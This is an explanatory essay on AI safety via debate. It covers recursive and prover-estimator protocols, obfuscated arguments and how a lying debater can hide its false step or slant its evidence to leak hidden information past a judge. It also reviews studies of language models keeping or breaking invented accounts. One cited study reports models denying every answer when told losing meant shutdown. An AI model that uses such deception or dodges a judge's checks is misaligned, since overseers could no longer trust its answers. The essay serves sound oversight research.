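The protocol needs K because a liar could otherwise divide a lie into many tiny errors. Suppose the final answer is yes only if 1,000 separate judgements are all yes, and each has a 99.9% chance of being yes. The chance of a final yes is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A liar who states 100% for each judgement raises that chance to 100%, although each statement is off by only 0.1 percentage points. In this example K is above 600, and the formula requires trillions of ratings.

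Even when K is 1, A's stated probability must be within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, and checking it takes about 20 million ratings. That number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is too many to collect for one caffeine study. A practical version would presumably accept a much wider tolerance. The number of ratings grows with K², so the method saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

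The protocol can also produce the wrong verdict. An honest A with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a liar with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

### Biases within the tolerance

Any tolerance lets a debater bias its answers slightly. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue examine a debater that shifts every stated probability slightly in the same direction. They prove that a shift below 1/(16d) changes the debater's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. When K is 1, that allows a shift of about 0.04 points at every step.

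The debater in their model wants to pass on information that the judge didn't ask for, not to win with a false answer. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, which it is, and the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with accurate evidence while selecting and slanting that evidence to point towards maintenance. In the mathematical version, the debater shifts its probabilities up if a hidden hypothesis is true and down if it is false.

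Each step reveals very little information, but the amounts add up. For a shift of Δ and a debate of T steps, the total grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off at a fixed share of the uncertainty about the hypothesis. When Δ is 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps, so with the constants in the proof, the result guarantees substantial leakage only in extremely long debates.

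Holland and colleagues propose a second kind of challenge, in which B claims that A has drifted over the last W steps instead of disputing one probability. The judge collects ratings for all those steps and averages the differences between A's probabilities and the ratings, keeping the plus and minus signs. Honest sampling errors go in both directions and largely cancel, but a persistent bias does not. The judge rules against A if the average is at least 1/(4d√W) in either direction.

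When the claim under debate is true, an unbiased debater provably still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one with a steady bias of 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150, where W is the number of steps in the window. To catch biases as small as 1/(16d), the window must cover 256 steps. The judge must then check every step in the window, and check each one more carefully. When K is 1, a drift challenge over 256 steps takes about 11 billion ratings, compared with 20 million for a single step.

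The check catches this debater because its bias is consistent. A debater that shifted its probabilities up and down in a prearranged pattern could keep the average shift near zero, and someone who knew the pattern could still read the message. So the paper claims protection only against the strategy it studies, not against all leaks through transcripts.

### When limited checking makes a judge worse

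All these protocols specify which claim the judge checks and what follows from the result. A 2026 experiment with language models found that a judge who has to decide both for itself can do worse with a few checks than with none.

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, along with 106 questions that required combining several facts. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could see the description, each argued for one of the answers over three rounds. The judge, which could not see the description, was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

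Before deciding, the judge could check a limited number of factual claims from the debate with an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The oracle classified each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the description. Each percentage for up to five checks comes from 318 debates, three per question. The researcher tried 20 checks only with the larger judge, in 39 debates.

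| Checks allowed | Liar wins, 70B judge | Liar wins, 8B judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The liar won 7.5 percentage points more often with two checks than with none, against either judge. It won less often with five checks than with two, but still more often than with none. With 20 checks it won none of the 39 debates, but this is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, because the liar would be expected to win fewer than one of 39 debates at its win rate without checks.

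The researcher read the debates that judges got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of its new errors, the larger judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". According to the text, the party had paid, but there was no mention of a dispute. The oracle should have answered that the text did not address the claim, but it answered no, which counted against the honest side.

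In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and took the oracle's confirmation as a reason to believe the liar's answer. This mistake is easy to make because most of what a careful liar says may be true. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, a liar who hides one false leaf makes 2,046 claims below the main claim, and only ten of them are false. A judge who picked one of those claims at random would find it true 99.5% of the time.

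The oracle's wrong answers come partly from a fault in the design, and a better oracle might remove many of them. The models were also far from the strongest available in 2026, and repeated debates on the same 106 questions provide less evidence than 318 separate questions would. The smaller judge's mistake seems more general, since people also tend to trust a speaker after confirming something the speaker said.

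Recursive debate guards against that mistake by making the checked claim decide the result. If the rules let the opponent choose the claim and the judge rules on that claim alone, confirming a true but irrelevant statement cannot help the liar.

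## Arguments whose false step neither debater can find

Letting the opponent choose which claim the judge checks works only if the opponent can recognise a false one. An *obfuscated argument* contains a false step that neither debater can find, although both know the conclusion is false. The liar doesn't need a false account of the world, because nearly everything it says is true. It also doesn't need to adapt, because it doesn't know which claims to protect.

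UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to this problem among the main things debate still needs, along with good human input and guarantees about exploration during training.

### No factor below X, none above X

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors besides itself.

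A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, then by a theorem of Fermat's, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. More refined tests work quickly even on enormous numbers.

The honest debater runs such a test on RSA-2048 and defends it with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it reports that a number is not prime. The liar says that RSA-2048 is prime. It picks a number X and claims, separately, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X.

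If the liar's argument is taken literally, the honest debater can identify a false claim in it, because one factor of RSA-2048 must be smaller than its square root and the other larger. If X is below the square root, the second claim is false, and if X is above it, the first is false. The liar can fix this by discussing only numbers up to the square root, since every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its own square root. Then only one of the two claims is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which.

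The smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so a debater who could always pick the half containing it would find it after about 1,024 choices. Picking the right half every time is therefore as hard as factoring the number, and the honest debater has no known efficient way to do that.

If the liar divides the range into 1,048,576 intervals and says that each contains no factor, all but one of its claims are true. It gives the same answer about every interval, whatever the opponent has asked before, so it stays globally consistent with almost no effort. Unlike the liar who treated 4 as prime, it doesn't have to remember where its exception is.

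The liar can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that one of the claims about the primality test must be wrong but that it can't tell which. For both arguments, the judge then sees one debater vouch for every step and the other say that there is a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the liar's.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so if an opponent finds no mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. They worry about cases where the two arguments look more alike, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

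### A recipe for hiding the false step

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. The liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar claims that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends both claims in the same way.

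The recipe is easiest to check in formal logic. Write P ⇒ Q for "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false claim that 2 + 2 = 5, and let A be the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even. Nobody knows whether A is true. The liar claims both A and A ⇒ F. Only A is false if the digit is odd, and only A ⇒ F is false if it is even.

To defend A, the liar picks another unknown proposition, B, and claims both B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, it does the same with a third proposition, C. Exactly one of the four new claims is false:

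| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | B ⇒ A |
| false | false | either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | either | true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | either | false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false. A judge would not accept that a digit of π is relevant to 2 + 2, so the full recipe requires subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make.

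### An error of 1/128 of a prime

The liar in the factoring example starts with a single false step, but Barnes and colleagues describe a counting debate where the liar starts with a larger error and divides it until it almost disappears.

Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly only in ranges of up to 1,024 numbers. For longer ranges they have to estimate, but they happen to know there are 82,025 primes from 0 to 1,048,575. The liar claims 82,033, which is eight too many.

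The liar estimates the count for each half of the range. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its estimates (43,390 and 38,635) are exactly right, though neither debater can be sure of this. The estimates add up to eight less than the liar's total, so it adds four to each and claims 43,394 and 38,639. The honest debater can only compare these claims with its own estimates, so it can't detect an error of four in about 40,000. The honest debater then opens one half at random.

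The liar then divides the error of four into two and two, and at the next split divides each two into one and one. After that, whenever a false range is split, one half has the correct count and the other has one prime too many. Ten splits produce 1,024 ranges that the debaters can count exactly. Only eight of them have false counts, so the honest debater has one chance in 128 of ending up at a range where it can prove the liar wrong.

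The errors still add up to eight at every level, so the proof that a false count leads down to a false leaf still holds. But the honest debater can no longer follow the false counts down to that leaf. Each random choice puts about half of the remaining errors out of reach, so the liar is fairly safe if there are many more splits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors. Here there are 10 splits and the logarithm is 3. The liar needs good estimates, though, because poor ones would add more errors.

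### What happened in the physics debates

The problem also came up in debates between people. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the liar could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the higher pressure in one pipe makes its water go further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

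A judge might find the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But the judge would then be weighing one whole argument against another, and recursive debate is supposed to make that unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano later concluded that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

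The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Even partial versions had 20 or 30 claims, many of which could have undermined the conclusion if wrong. The largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the leaves, which the team thought was probably unreasonable.

This evidence comes from a small group who were trying to build such arguments and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the grounds for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy without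 being able to explain why to a layperson.

### Why questioning copies finds nothing

In the factoring debate, the honest debater can't draw out a contradiction through cross-examination, because all the liar's copies answer that every interval is free of factors. The flaw is in a fixed place, but the copies' answers don't show where, and the copies can't find it either.

Making the liar commit to all its claims in writing fails for the same reason. The honest debater still has to find the false one. Barnes and Christiano left the problem of obfuscated arguments unsolved.

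### Testing a fresh copy on a planted problem

A debater who vouches for every interval claims to be able to tell whether an interval contains a factor. The honest debater can test that ability without having it, by picking two secret primes, multiplying them, and giving the product to a copy of the liar that hasn't seen the original debate. If the copy says that no interval contains a factor, the honest debater names an interval that contains one of the secret primes, and the judge checks by division.

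This test compares what a debater claims to know about two different problems, whereas ordinary cross-examination compares its answers about one. The test could therefore catch a liar whose answers about RSA-2048 are all consistent.

The obvious objection is that the copy could answer "I don't know", since even a fresh copy can notice that it doesn't know the secret factors. The honest debater could say that a debater who keeps failing similar problems shouldn't be trusted on this one, but the judge would need some reason to think the problems are about equally hard. No one knows how to state that similarity precisely enough for a proof and still have it apply to useful cases.

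The planted problem must also look like the original. If the honest debater chooses the primes in an unusual way, the copy may recognise the test and admit ignorance only on that problem.

Some problems can't be planted. Suppose the task is to find a string w that gives a hash of all zeros when joined to a given string x. With a good hash function, creating an example with a known solution is as hard as solving one. Planting is easy if the target can be any string y, because the honest debater can choose x and w, hash the joined string, and use the result as y.

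### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, splits claims into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show that those estimates are wrong.

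Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. A reviewer can reasonably say the program is probably full of bugs without knowing where they are, and its author may not know either.

In the version corrected in July 2026, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small payment if it matches her answer.
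2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true.
4. If Alice said "too low", her payment is proportional to the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" pays nothing.
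5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. When the debate reaches a leaf, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payments grow by a constant factor, ρ, from each round to the next.

In the factoring debate, Bob runs a primality test and gives the liar's answer a probability of zero. Suppose Alice then splits the range into 100 intervals and claims that each contains no factor, when exactly one does. Bob says that exactly one of her 100 claims is false and that each has a 1/100 chance of being false. This fits his first estimate, because the number is composite in every case he considers possible.

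Alice now has to pick an interval and say whether 99% is too low or too high. If she says "too low" about an interval chosen at random, she gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. She could gain if she knew which interval contained the factor, but neither debater knows. In the usual form of recursive debate, this ignorance protects her, but here it stops her from winning anything.

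### Stability and the drug studies

A dishonest Bob can give the same reply to a true argument. Suppose a true claim depends on all 12 of its subclaims, and all 12 are true. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero, then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1/12 chance of being false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but wrong by only 1/12 about each subclaim. After five splits like this, he needs to be wrong by only 1 part in 248,832 at a leaf, and Alice earns almost nothing for pointing that out.

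The protocol therefore guarantees Alice a reward only if her argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when Bob is wrong by at most ε about each subclaim, the chance that the main claim comes out wrong is at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are connected.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug find that it works, when two-thirds of them do. With 12 studies, eight are favourable, and Bob must claim that at least two of those are wrong to deny the majority. His least conspicuous option is to say that two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong. He must then give each of the eight a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. When the conclusion needs all 12 subclaims to be true, ρ is 12.

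The growing payments put a heavy penalty on this larger error. Suppose the drug debate has only one split. With ρ = 4, Alice's opening answer is worth 1/16, errors at the split count for 1/4 of their size, and errors at a leaf count in full. An honest Bob would pay Alice 1/16 for her correct opening answer, but a lying Bob avoids that payment by giving the claim a probability of zero.

If Bob then gives each of the eight studies a 1/4 chance of being wrong, Alice picks one, says that it is more than 75% likely to be right, and earns 1/4 when the judge upholds it. If he tells the truth about the studies instead, his two sets of estimates contradict each other, and Alice earns 1/4 at the split. Either way, he loses four times what the lie saved him.

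### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts, one for true arguments and one for false arguments. Let d be the number of splits between the main claim and a leaf.

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful Bob is and whatever he does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here P is the proportion of questions that Alice answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by doing more computation.

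So Alice does better by answering correctly if η is small enough. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a liar gains nothing by choosing a fragile argument. But both results are about average rewards and don't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate.

The theorem also relies on Bob being able to use Alice's abilities. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the setting gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were the same model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might be able to hide flaws from Bob.

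### What Bob's estimates cost

If Bob opened subclaims at random, he would find a single flaw about once in qᵈ debates, where q is the number of subclaims per split and d is the number of splits. With 12 subclaims per split and five splits, that is once in 248,832 debates. Under the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρᵈ, which is 1,024 for five splits when ρ is 4.

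The debates themselves are expensive, though. The proof bounds the size of Bob's computation by

O(q × 2³q × n × d² / η²), where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q

and n is the length of the question. The exponential factor arises because Bob has to consider all the combinations of q true or false answers. With 12 subclaims, it is already about 69 billion.

The margin η also has to be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or it would hide the difference between a truthful Alice and a lying one. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as ρ²ᵈ, while the complete tree has qᵈ leaves, so the bound can show a saving over writing out the whole tree only if q is larger than ρ². When ρ is 4, each split needs at least 17 subclaims, which makes the exponential factor more than two quadrillion. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less.

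The proof doesn't provide a way to train that estimator either. It constructs Bob by gradient descent, adjusting his estimates whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, because each step uses the true answers, which could take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find one by other means.

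The first attempt to do so failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models as provers and estimators on questions about long passages of text. They trained the estimator to predict a stronger model's verdicts and the prover by reinforcement learning. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

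Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. But their largest model had only eight billion parameters, their trees were shallow, and the rewards were noisy. They didn't get as far as testing obfuscated arguments, so the experiment gives more evidence about how hard the game is to train than about whether it solves the original problem.

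### Commitment returns at the leaves

Alice can adapt during the debate because she sees Bob's estimates before choosing which subclaim to open, and can then decide how to split it. In the last round, however, a copy of Alice with no context from the debate must supply the underlying evidence.

The answers at the leaves therefore come from a single table, as in cross-examination, and Alice can't fit the evidence to the path that led to each leaf.

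The protocol therefore requires one fixed account at the leaves, which prevents adaptive lying about the evidence, and uses Bob's estimates against a liar whose answers are already the same on every path, like the one in the factoring debate.

### What the correction changed, and which truths still lose

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving described in June 2025, Bob gave one probability for each subclaim, which could depend on whether the earlier subclaims were true. In the corrected protocol, he gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The number of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, q, so the protocol is practical only with few subclaims per split.

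The stability condition in the 2025 description required Bob's doubts to shrink at each level up the tree. If he gave each subclaim a probability of 90%, he should give the main claim something like 95%. The corrected version instead lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the guaranteed reward gets smaller as ρ increases.

Barnes pointed out that the 2025 version ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof where every step has to be correct. The corrected version doesn't strictly exclude these arguments, but it doesn't help much with them. If a claim depends on all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q, and Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks about as fast as the odds of finding a flaw by opening branches at random.

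For this reason, Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. The judge there had to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a judge who rejects both has not done that. A long proof that a primality test works could lose along with the liar's claims about intervals, even if both debaters understood the proof perfectly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can fail on questions to which both debaters know the answer. They suggest that debaters supply computer-checked proofs in the language Lean for mathematical subclaims, and use prover-estimator debate for subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

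Alice can also make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Twelve studies that all used the same faulty data would look like twelve separate reasons. So when Alice uses voting to get stability, soundness is no longer free of assumptions, because it depends on the evidence being independent.

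The algebra behind sum-check spreads a single error over many places, so it could supply plenty of independent evidence for almost anything. Irving explained in the comments that the theorem rules this out by requiring Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims, and she generally couldn't calculate the encoded ones.

Other truths may have no suitable argument. Barnes mentioned a model that learns to translate a language without seeing translated examples. It might translate a sentence correctly using patterns across an enormous amount of text, yet have no short, stable argument that would let a judge confirm the translation.

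## What a false account costs to hold, and what language models do

A lying debater needs some false account of the world unless it can rely on an obfuscated argument. Whether that account is harder to maintain than the truth depends partly on how many other facts are connected to the lie.

### Isolated and entangled facts

Suppose Alice tosses a coin alone, sees heads, pockets the coin and tells Bob it landed tails. The toss left almost no traces, so nearly every other question Bob could ask has the same true answer either way. Alice only has to remember that she said tails. How the coin landed is an *isolated* fact. A fact is *entangled* if changing it would also change the answers to many other questions. Whether 4 is prime is entangled with the rest of arithmetic, so a liar who says 4 is prime must also deny that 2 times 2 is 4 if anyone asks.

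Whether a fact is isolated or tied to other facts depends on the setting. If the toss decided who would pay for dinner, Alice may also have to explain a restaurant bill. The rules of the debate matter too, because the liar doesn't need answers to questions the rules forbid.

Isolated lies are easy to maintain, but debate could never catch them anyway. Suppose a debater lies about how a coin landed and nothing else depends on the toss. No chain of subclaims then leads from the toss to something the judge can check, so an honest opponent can't expose the lie. Debate can only settle questions whose answers are connected to facts the judge can check. On those questions, a liar has to contradict the facts somewhere, though perhaps in only a few places.

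### False accounts that already exist

Coherence theories of truth hold, roughly, that a statement is true if it belongs to a system of statements that fit together. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that false statements can fit together too. His example was "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". William Stubbs, a historian and bishop of Oxford who died in 1901, never murdered anyone. But a novelist could invent a victim, a trial and newspaper reports, and nothing inside the story would show that it was false. Defenders of the theory reply that they mean the system of beliefs people actually hold, including those that come from observation. In a recursive debate, the judge supplies the observation by checking the last claim.

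Inventing the bishop's trial takes effort, which a liar can avoid by borrowing a wrong theory that other people have already worked out. Suppose the debate is about whether clocks on GPS satellites run at the same rate as clocks on the ground. Because of relativity, the satellite clocks would gain about 38 microseconds a day if engineers didn't correct for it. A liar who says the rates are the same can answer from Newton's physics, where time passes at the same rate everywhere. Textbooks set out its consequences in detail, and its calculations are usually simpler than the relativistic ones. This liar stores nothing new and may do less work per answer than the honest debater, but comparing the clocks would show that its claim is false.

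The judge's own beliefs are another ready-made account. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described this danger in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The people have trained a second system to answer questions about the vault, and they want it to report what the guarding system knows, which is that the diamond is gone. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and says that the diamond is still there. The two kinds of system give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases can't show which one it has produced.

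A debater that worked this way would need a good model of the judge rather than a store of lies, and any debater trained to persuade will probably acquire one. Its answers would be about as consistent as the judge's beliefs, and the judge is unlikely to notice where those beliefs conflict. Its answers are the same on every path if it relies on what the judge believed before the debate, but if it tracks the judge's changing opinions, it is an adaptive liar. Predicting the judge takes computation, but it may take less than explaining a truth that the judge finds hard to understand.

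### Memory or computation

A liar can use either memory or computation to stay consistent. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun et al., 2025) compares two ways of playing a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks questions such as "Is it heavier than a cat?". A player who has an object in mind makes one comparison per question, however long the game lasts. A player without one must choose answers so that at least one object still fits everything said so far, which takes more work with each question. If that player checks each new answer against every earlier one, 100 questions take 4,950 checks, compared with 100 comparisons for the player with an object in mind.

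A fixed false account takes little work to use once the player has chosen it, whereas improvising becomes laborious. A liar in the prime-counting debate avoids most of that work, because each pair of counts only has to add up to the total above it. Recursive debate doesn't return to old branches, so improvising is easier there than in an open-ended interrogation.

### Thinking of a number

Guessing games test whether language models can hold an invented account at all. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and names an object when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its answers. It behaves like someone who cheats by never choosing an object, though it need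 not intend to cheat.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain why a chat assistant has nowhere to keep a secret number. Its weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The intermediate values it stores while processing the text depend only on that text, so they can't record a choice the text doesn't determine. Many systems delete the model's hidden reasoning after each turn. The only place left is the visible conversation, where writing the number down would reveal it.

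A model that names a number at the end of the game may not have chosen it earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to test this. The user asks the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". The game then runs without randomness until the last reply, when randomness is switched on and the model names its number. Every run is identical up to that reply, so if the runs produce different numbers, the model can't have chosen one earlier.

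Huang and colleagues tested 17 models on a similar game. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked about one number per fresh conversation, 200 times for each number. If a player has chosen a number, its probabilities of answering yes to the ten questions must add up to 1. Eleven of the models had totals below 0.05, so they almost always answered no, whichever number they were asked about. Models with hidden reasoning also fell short of 1, with o4-mini at 0.03, o3-mini at 0.205 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.64.

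One version of GPT-4o came close, with a total of 1.085. But it said yes mainly to 7, and its total rose to 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 with a range of 1 to 20. A model with a strong enough preference for 7 could look as if it had chosen a number, and even be globally consistent, without having stored anything.

### How soon models contradict themselves

These games also test path consistency, which should be easier. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 200 games of up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others by size, weight and similar properties. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of the games without a contradiction. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game, after about 41 questions on average.

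Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the missing object. But when they told GPT-4o which object to use at every question and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Poor comparisons must therefore explain many of the failures. A liar that makes such mistakes would have trouble even if it were given a fixed false account.

Another of their tests used a mind-reading trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, then gives instructions for copying, moving and removing them. If a person follows the instructions, the last number left always matches the one they set aside near the start. Most models without hidden reasoning gave matching numbers in fewer than 6% of trials, while o3-mini did so in 96.7% and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150. The reasoning models could wait until they were asked for the result, then pick four numbers and work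 through the whole trick. They had made up a consistent past after the fact, as an adaptive liar needs to do.

Kocakir and Ugurdag played a number game with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The assistant claimed to have chosen a five-digit number with no repeated digits, then scored each guess by how many digits were right and in the right place. There are 27,216 such numbers, few enough for a computer to check after every answer whether any still fit. In all five games, the assistant's answers ruled out every number, by turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685. When the player guessed that number, the assistant said that only two digits were in the right place.

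The researchers also simulated players who never choose a number:

- A player who ignores its earlier answers contradicts itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games.
- One who takes them into account on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games.
- One who always takes them into account, and answers as a randomly chosen remaining number would, never contradicts itself. Its games last 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games with an honest player.
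- One who always gives the answer that keeps the most numbers possible stretches the average to 8.37 guesses.

A competent improviser can look the same as a player with a real secret, but small lapses add up quickly. The voice games are weak evidence about what a strong reasoning model could do, because there were few of them, all were in Turkish on a single account, and a voice assistant has little time to reason.

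### A place to write the secret down

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model stays consistent across copies of the same conversation. The model chose a secret word and answered four turns of guesses. The researchers then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal the word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. The model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest. Each percentage below comes from 50 games.

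| What the model keeps between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| only the visible conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| all its private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| a private note, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The notes were typically under 100 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. The models therefore needed very little memory to hold one invented account across branches, once they had somewhere to store it. When the models played a patient with a secret disease, their scores with the same kind of note were less even, at 70%, 96%, 18% and 56%. Qwen3 32B, which scored 18%, often revealed the disease, which counted as a failure.

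If the system saves a liar's private notes along with the liar, every copy under cross-examination starts with the same false account, so their answers will probably agree. The Hangman test checks only whether the model sticks to one word, which is easier than keeping up a false account of the world, where the liar has to answer many kinds of question.

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying method to models with a reason to lie. The model picked an object from a short list and wrote its choice in a separate field of every reply. After some general questions, the researchers made one copy of the conversation for each object and asked in each whether that object was the one chosen. Without any threat, three models always admitted to one of the objects. When told that losing meant immediate shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.7% of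 games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. Comparing the copies exposed the lie, which no one could have caught from the yes-or-no answers in a single copy.

### Unrelated follow-up questions

If lying changes how a model answers afterwards, a judge might detect the lie without finding a contradiction. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 tell lies and truths, then asked it a fixed set of 48 unrelated yes-or-no questions. They asked each question in a fresh copy of the conversation and trained a simple classifier on the answers.

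The classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so 0.5 is chance. Its AUC was above 0.99 on new factual questions and 0.76 on role-plays where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless, because it never admitted to a lie.

The type of question made a big difference in the role-plays. Scores based on the probabilities the model gave to yes and no were 0.85 for questions about lying, 0.81 for ambiguous or nonsensical ones, and only 0.64 for factual ones. A model that lies about a phone battery can still answer truthfully that Venezuela is not in Asia, because the factual questions are unrelated to its lie.

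In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retested the method at the UK AI Security Institute. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is again chance. The median was 0.85 for models that lied because a prompt told them to, and 0.50 for 13 models that the team had fine-tuned to hide something. Some of this drop comes from the type of lie, because the method also did poorly when the researchers used prompts instead of fine-tuning to produce one of the hidden behaviours.

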